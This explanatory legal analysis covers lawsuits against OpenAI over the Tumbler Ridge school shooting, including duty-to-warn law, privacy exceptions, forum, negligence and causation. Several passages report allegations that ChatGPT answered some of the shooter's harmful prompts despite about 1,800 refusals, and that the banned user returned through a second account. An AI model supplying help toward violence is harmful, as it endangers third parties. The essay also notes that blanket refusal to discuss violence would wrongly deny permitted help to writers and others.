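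Canada's Supreme Court took a somewhat broader view of who counts as identifiable in *Smith v. Jones* (1999), a case from British Columbia. A man awaiting sentence had told a psychiatrist in detail how he planned to kidnap, rape and kill sex workers in one Vancouver neighbourhood. The court accepted that a group could be identifiable, and that a threat could be imminent without a fixed date if it was clear and serious enough to create a sense of urgency. But the court was deciding when the psychiatrist was allowed to reveal confidential information, and it did not decide when a doctor is required to.

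### Is OpenAI like a therapist?

In a motion to dismiss that became public on 7 December, OpenAI denied having the same "special duty to warn as a psychotherapist" whose patient seriously threatens a readily identifiable person, Bot Mutiny reported, citing TechCrunch.

The comparison between OpenAI and a therapist has some merit. People tell ChatGPT things they would tell a therapist, and Altman argued in 2025 that these conversations deserved similar privacy. OpenAI also employed people to read worrying chats and judge whether the user was dangerous. It is a little awkward for the company to want the confidentiality that therapists have without taking on their responsibility, though it could reasonably say that it has not promised to diagnose or treat its users.

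But the differences are larger. A therapist chooses to treat a patient, meets them repeatedly, and is trained to judge their state of mind. Many therapists can also start the process of sending a dangerous patient to hospital. OpenAI had hundreds of millions of users, and its reviewers had never spoken to this one. They could close the account, but they could not control what the user did afterwards.

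The plaintiffs would find it even harder to show that there was an identifiable victim. The June chats, as described so far, involved a famous shopping mall but no particular person. Even if a court treated the people at that mall as an identifiable group, the shooter attacked other people, at home and at a school.

The plaintiffs could reply that an identifiable victim matters much less when the question is whether to call the police. A therapist can't warn every shopper in a city, but OpenAI needed to tell only one police force. California's Supreme Court did not accept this distinction in *Thompson*, though it seems sensible, and held that the county didn't have to warn the police either. The plaintiffs would have to argue that the ruling applies only to public agencies releasing offenders, or persuade a court to create a new duty for AI companies.

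British Columbia's courts would start from similar principles. Canadian law generally doesn't require people to protect others from a danger they didn't create, but it makes some exceptions for businesses. A bar that serves a customer too much alcohol can be liable to people he hits while driving home. The plaintiffs could compare OpenAI to the bar, since it profits from a service that may make some customers more dangerous. The comparison depends on whether ChatGPT made the shooter more dangerous, and OpenAI's failure to call the police doesn't establish that it did.

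### What privacy law allowed

OpenAI didn't need a duty to warn in order to be allowed to call the police. The US Stored Communications Act generally prohibits the services it covers from revealing the contents of customers' messages, but it lets a company give them to a government agency if the company believes in good faith that an emergency involving "danger of death or serious physical injury to any person" requires disclosure without delay. In 2002, Congress removed the word "immediate" before "danger", so the exception as written may be looser than OpenAI's 2025 referral threshold, although "emergency" and "without delay" still suggest some urgency.

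The Act counts only American agencies as government agencies, so on a literal reading the exception doesn't cover sending messages straight to the RCMP. OpenAI could have sent the chats to the FBI, as it later did with the chats of the farmer in Brazil. It could also have given the RCMP the user's name and account details, which the Act protects much less strictly than messages.

Whether the Act covers chatbot conversations is unsettled. It applies to services that carry messages between people, such as email, and to services that store or process data for the public. ChatGPT doesn't obviously carry messages to anyone. It does process what users type, but the Act's storage and processing provisions cover only companies that can't use the material for other purposes, and OpenAI may use many people's chats to train its models. A California appeals court reasoned similarly in 2024 when it ruled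 that the Act did not protect messages held by Snap and Meta, but the state's Supreme Court agreed to review the decision. Judge Corley's sealing order left the question open for ChatGPT.

Either way, the Act left OpenAI a lawful way to report the user in June 2025.

Canadian privacy law did not prevent a warning either. The federal law for private companies lets them disclose personal information without consent to someone who needs it because of an emergency that threatens anyone's life, health or security. The company must then tell the person whose information it disclosed, in writing. British Columbia has a similar exception for "compelling circumstances" affecting someone's health or safety. Federal law also lets a company report information to a government institution if it reasonably believes the information relates to a crime that someone is about to commit.

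None of these Canadian exceptions uses the word "imminent". OpenAI's reviewers might still have doubted that violent scenarios with no date were an emergency. But the law probably allowed the company to tell the police, and the privacy concerns its lawyers raised in 2025 were mostly reasons for choosing not to.

### The motions to move the lawsuits to British Columbia

OpenAI's September motions concern where the cases should be heard. They rely on *forum non conveniens*, a doctrine that lets a judge dismiss a properly filed lawsuit because a court in another country is much better placed to hear it. If the cases were dismissed, the plaintiffs could file again in British Columbia.

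On 2 September, MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026) summarised a motion in which OpenAI argued that the police officers, mental health providers, school officials and much of the evidence about causation were in British Columbia. A California court can't compel those witnesses to testify. By 18 September OpenAI had filed dozens of these motions. Weichel reported that in one of them OpenAI said the shooting raised questions about British Columbia's "local law enforcement, mental-health treatment, firearms regulation, and schools".

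That list also points to OpenAI's likely argument about causation, that other institutions knew the shooter much better and had far more power to intervene. The company said the lawsuits would overlap with "Canada's ongoing examination of its own institutions and policy choices".

OpenAI is right about where most of the evidence on police and doctors is. But the people who decided against a referral, and presumably their notes, are mostly in California. The better location for the case therefore depends partly on whether it is harder to resolve what OpenAI did with the warning signs or what the RCMP would have done with a report.

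OpenAI's argument that British Columbia has the greater interest in the cases also weakened when the province itself sued in California, as Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting* reported. A court could still decide that the cases belong in Canada, but OpenAI can hardly claim that the province wants them heard there.

The families also have a financial reason to choose California, and OpenAI has one to prefer British Columbia. American juries can award far more than Canadian courts. Canada's Supreme Court has capped compensation for pain and suffering in injury cases, now at somewhat under half a million Canadian dollars, and British Columbia's law on wrongful deaths doesn't compensate relatives for their grief.

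### The motion to dismiss

In its motion to dismiss, OpenAI argues that the plaintiffs have no valid legal claim. At this stage a judge generally assumes that the facts in a complaint are true and decides whether those facts would be enough for the plaintiffs to win. OpenAI can therefore win on the duty to warn without proving that its reviewers judged the account correctly.

OpenAI also defended ChatGPT's behaviour. According to company figures reported by Bot Mutiny, ChatGPT refused over 1,800 of the shooter's prompts and suggested professional help more than 500 times. OpenAI accused the plaintiffs of quoting the conversations selectively and disputed their claim that updates in autumn 2025 had made violent content easier to get. It said that the shooter complained about the newer updates and threatened to switch to another AI model, and that the shooter's use of ChatGPT then fell by more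 than 90%.

The numbers are hard to interpret without the total number of prompts that broke the rules. ChatGPT answered 700 such prompts if the shooter sent 2,500, but only ten if the shooter sent 1,810. Even one harmful answer could matter if it gave the shooter something useful. TechCrunch noted that OpenAI's defence doesn't necessarily contradict what the plaintiffs say the chatbot did.

The refusals may also help the plaintiffs, because they show that ChatGPT's safeguards repeatedly detected improper requests from this user. Even spread over a year, 1,800 refusals would be about five a day, yet OpenAI says it found the second account only after the attack. Many harmless users also get refusals, so the company couldn't report everyone who receives one. But someone who received hundreds more refusals after OpenAI had banned their account for violence should have been a good candidate for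 human review.

By 8 December no hearing date or response from the plaintiffs to this motion had been reported.

### Negligence and aiding and abetting

The plaintiffs are suing for negligence, claiming that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care and that people died as a result. The complaints filed on 2 September allege that the company knew the user was planning the attack and made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). "Planning the attack" is an exaggeration if its staff knew in June only about violent scenarios set at a mall, because the shooter had apparently not yet chosen the school.

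The plaintiffs can argue negligence in two ways. The first is that OpenAI failed to act while someone else became dangerous, which requires them to show a special relationship. The second is that OpenAI itself increased the danger through ChatGPT, for instance because it encouraged the shooter or gave practical advice. California law generally requires businesses to take reasonable care not to create risks, so the second argument might avoid the *Tarasoff* problem. It would also make the missing police report less central to the case.

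The plaintiffs might also argue that OpenAI took on a responsibility by choosing to look for violent users. Someone who volunteers to protect others can be liable for doing it carelessly. But courts usually require that the careless effort increased the danger or that someone relied on the effort. The people of Tumbler Ridge didn't know OpenAI was reading this user's chats, so they can't have relied on it. The plaintiffs could say the ban increased the danger because OpenAI could no longer monitor the account, but the company had no obligation to keep monitoring it.

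Aiding and abetting is harder to prove than negligence. Under California law, the plaintiffs would generally have to show that OpenAI knew about the specific wrong the shooter would commit and gave substantial help or encouragement, and failing to call the police normally doesn't count as help.

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court ruled that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack just by letting the Islamic State use their services and failing to remove the group. The justices interpreted a federal terrorism law, so the ruling doesn't bind a court applying California law, but OpenAI could cite their reasoning. The plaintiffs could answer that Twitter mostly displayed posts by other people, while ChatGPT wrote its own replies to the shooter.

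Timing also makes this claim harder to establish. OpenAI's staff knew about the first account and closed it. ChatGPT may have later helped the same person through the second account, but the company says its staff didn't know whose account it was. The plaintiffs would have to connect what the staff knew in June with the chatbot's later answers, or persuade a court that information the software processed counts as the company's knowledge.

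### The Florida State University defence

OpenAI makes a similar argument in a federal lawsuit in which a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI responds that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

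OpenAI's claim that it couldn't have known about the danger is more persuasive in Florida, where it has said it identified the suspect's apparent account only after the shooting. In the Tumbler Ridge case, about a dozen employees had discussed the user eight months before the attack. If OpenAI wins in Florida because it didn't know about the danger, the ruling would help it little in California. A ruling that a chatbot company never has a duty to warn could help it a great deal there.

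### What the police already knew

Even if OpenAI had a duty to warn, the plaintiffs have to prove that breaking it made a difference. The RCMP already knew about some of the danger from the fire in 2023 and the repeated mental health calls. Officers had last gone to the home in the spring of 2025, when the concerns included self-harm.

Police also seized guns from the home at some point in the two years before the shooting. Their lawful owner asked for them back and got them about a month before the attack, according to a relative. The shooter's own licence, which only allowed a minor to borrow guns, had expired in 2024, but the mother had a valid one.

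It is not clear whether the returned guns were used at the school. Three days after the shooting, police said they didn't know where the main gun had come from. The shooter allegedly claimed to have stolen guns and ammunition from the family's safe, but investigators couldn't identify the individual guns from that claim.

### The case against James Cody Bryant

The most detailed public account of the planning comes from the US criminal case against Bryant, a 30-year-old from Bellingham, Washington. Early reports described Bryant as a man, but she uses female pronouns and also goes by Melody. Prosecutors charged her with conspiracy to murder people in a foreign country.

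In the complaint, FBI agent Joseph Rico wrote that Bryant met the shooter online about three years earlier and that they lost touch while the shooter was in an institution after the fire. They then spoke every day for the six months before the attack. They used Discord, a messaging platform where the shooter had two accounts, according to The Canadian Press' *FBI reveals what was in the killer's mind in Tumbler Ridge, B.C* (2026).

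Prosecutors allege that Bryant repeatedly gave the shooter tactical advice from August 2025, about two months after the ban, and sent money for parts of an explosive device. ABC News' *Washington state man charged with helping Canadian mass shooter plan for attack* (2026) also described the shooter's alleged messages about stealing the family's guns, hiding them in a bedroom and persuading someone else to buy ammunition. Bryant allegedly told investigators that she had advised against attacking a school because there would be too many young victims, and had suggested a grocery store or a church instead.

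The FBI says Bryant had the information and the ability to alert police, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. man charged over alleged role in Tumbler Ridge attack* (2026). If the allegations are true, she knew far more than OpenAI's reviewers did in June. But prosecutors accuse her of helping with the murders, not just of keeping quiet, so the charge doesn't mean that American law generally requires people to report a planned killing.

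A grand jury indicted Bryant on 14 October, which means only that it found enough evidence to pursue the charge (The Canadian Press, *U.S. grand jury indicts alleged Tumbler Ridge conspirator James Bryant*, 2026). She pleaded not guilty. Her lawyers say the government has misread the nearly 74,000 texts between her and the shooter (Charlebois, *Roommates agree to supervise alleged B.C. mass shooting co-conspirator if released*, 2026), and argue that the messages show she never wanted anyone to die (Associated Press, *Texts show U.S. resident charged in Canada school shooting isn’t a danger*, 2026).

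On 7 December, Judge Kymberly Evanson ordered Bryant held until her trial next year, finding no circumstances under which she could be released (The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders alleged Tumbler Ridge shooting co-conspirator to remain in custody* (2026)). The ruling concerned the risk of releasing her, and no jury has yet judged the evidence.

### The best case that a report would have mattered

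A report in June would have gone to a police force that already had reasons to worry about the teenager. An RCMP officer who knew about the fire, the mental health calls and the guns would have learned that the same person was spending days describing mass shootings. The police visit that spring had concerned self-harm, and OpenAI could have told them that other people might also be in danger.

A report to the police might have helped most by limiting access to the guns. If the police still held the guns in June and returned them in January, a record of the chats could have been on file when the owner asked for the guns back. The police could have objected, or at least insisted that the owner keep the guns somewhere else. An officer could also have told the mother about the chats, and she could have changed the lock on the safe.

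A report in June might have led police to open a file and check on the teenager again later that year, even if nobody foresaw the attack when the report was made. By autumn, if the US complaint is accurate, there was far more to find, including the Discord messages, the shooting practice and the hidden weapons.

### The best case that it would not have mattered

The police already knew that the shooter was a seriously unwell teenager living in a home with guns. They had intervened repeatedly, but the guns were still returned. OpenAI could have added some disturbing chats with no date, no named victim and a target that the shooter later dropped. Officers might have talked at the front door and left, much as the campus police did with Poddar.

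Police probably had no planned attack to uncover in June, either. Bryant's alleged advice to the shooter began in August, and the two discussed the choice of target after they resumed contact. Officers who searched the shooter's phone in June might have found an interest in massacres but no plan. Writing violent fantasies to a chatbot generally isn't a crime, and a hospital stay might have lasted days or weeks, not the eight months until the shooting.

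A visit could also have led the shooter to be more secretive. Prosecutors describe someone determined enough to steal guns, find another person to buy ammunition and get help from abroad. The shooter returned to ChatGPT after the ban and, according to OpenAI, considered using another company's chatbot when ChatGPT's answers became less satisfying.

### What the plaintiffs would have to prove

In both California and British Columbia, plaintiffs generally have to show that the harm would more likely than not have been avoided if the defendant had acted properly. Suppose, to use invented numbers, there was a 90% chance that the RCMP would have followed up on a report made in June, a 60% chance that officers would then have found enough to intervene, and a 40% chance that their intervention would still have been effective eight months later. The chance that a report would have prevented the shooting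 would then be about 22%.

A 22% chance of saving eight lives is an excellent reason to call the police, but it would not be enough to win the lawsuits. The shooting would probably have happened anyway, and courts in both places generally don't compensate people for losing a chance below 50%. OpenAI could therefore have made a terrible decision in June without being legally responsible for the deaths.

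A report in January 2026 would have been much more likely to help. The shooter was allegedly in daily contact with Bryant about the attack, and the guns were either already in the home or about to arrive there. If the same three chances were 90%, 90% and 80%, the combined chance would be about 65%, enough to meet the legal test.

The timing is a serious problem for the plaintiffs. OpenAI's staff knew about the user in June, when a report was less likely to prevent the attack. A report would probably have been more effective in the winter, but the company says it didn't know then that the banned user had returned. The plaintiffs' best answer may be that it should have known, which would make the second account more important to their case than the June debate.

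On the available evidence, a report to police in June would have had a real chance of preventing the shooting, but it is hard to say that prevention was likely. The RCMP's records could change that assessment, especially if they show when the guns were seized, why they were returned, and whether an officer who had read the chats would have objected to the return.

### How a ruling would affect what companies do

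If a court ruled that OpenAI had a duty to warn because its staff had read the chats, other AI companies would have a strong reason to report almost everyone they review. Suppose a missed threat costs a company $50 million in damages and a report costs it $5,000 in staff time. The company would save money by reporting anyone with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of carrying out an attack. In the earlier invented example, where 5 of every 1,000 reviewed accounts belonged to attackers, it might report all 1,000, and most of the harm would fall on the other 995 people.

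The company could also protect itself by reading fewer chats, since it would have no duty to report threats it hadn't found. Reviewers might avoid writing down that a threat seemed "credible" in case a plaintiff's lawyer later found the note. But a duty to report what a company finds doesn't always discourage it from looking. American law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material they find but doesn't require them to search for it, and OpenAI searches anyway.

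A duty to report threats a company *should* have known about would remove the advantage of not looking for them. But it would also push companies to monitor far more private conversations, including those of people who have never written anything violent. A small company might find it cheaper to have its chatbot refuse to discuss violence at all, which would be a loss to novelists and to people trying to talk themselves out of hurting someone.

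*Doing Their Duty* (2014), by the economist Griffin Edwards, compared American states before and after they adopted *Tarasoff*-style rules for therapists and estimated that mandatory duties to warn had increased homicides by about 5%. Patients may have stopped confiding in therapists, or therapists may have avoided dangerous patients. This is one study of a different relationship, and chatbot users may not know or care about the law. But it shows that a rule meant to produce more warnings may not prevent killings.

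If OpenAI wins on the duty to warn, companies could keep reading chats without worrying that what they learn will make them liable. They could also read an alarming conversation, close the account and tell nobody, with only bad publicity or a new law to stop them. OpenAI might not change its practice much, because it has already loosened its criteria for referring users to police, but a competitor that had never made a referral would have no new reason to start.

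A court could also adopt the therapists' rule and require reports only about threats to identifiable people. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to report the Florida man who named his ex-girlfriend, as it did voluntarily, but probably not a teenager who imagined shooting strangers in a mall. If the judge dismissed the cases because a June report probably wouldn't have prevented the attack, companies would still not know whether the law requires such reports.
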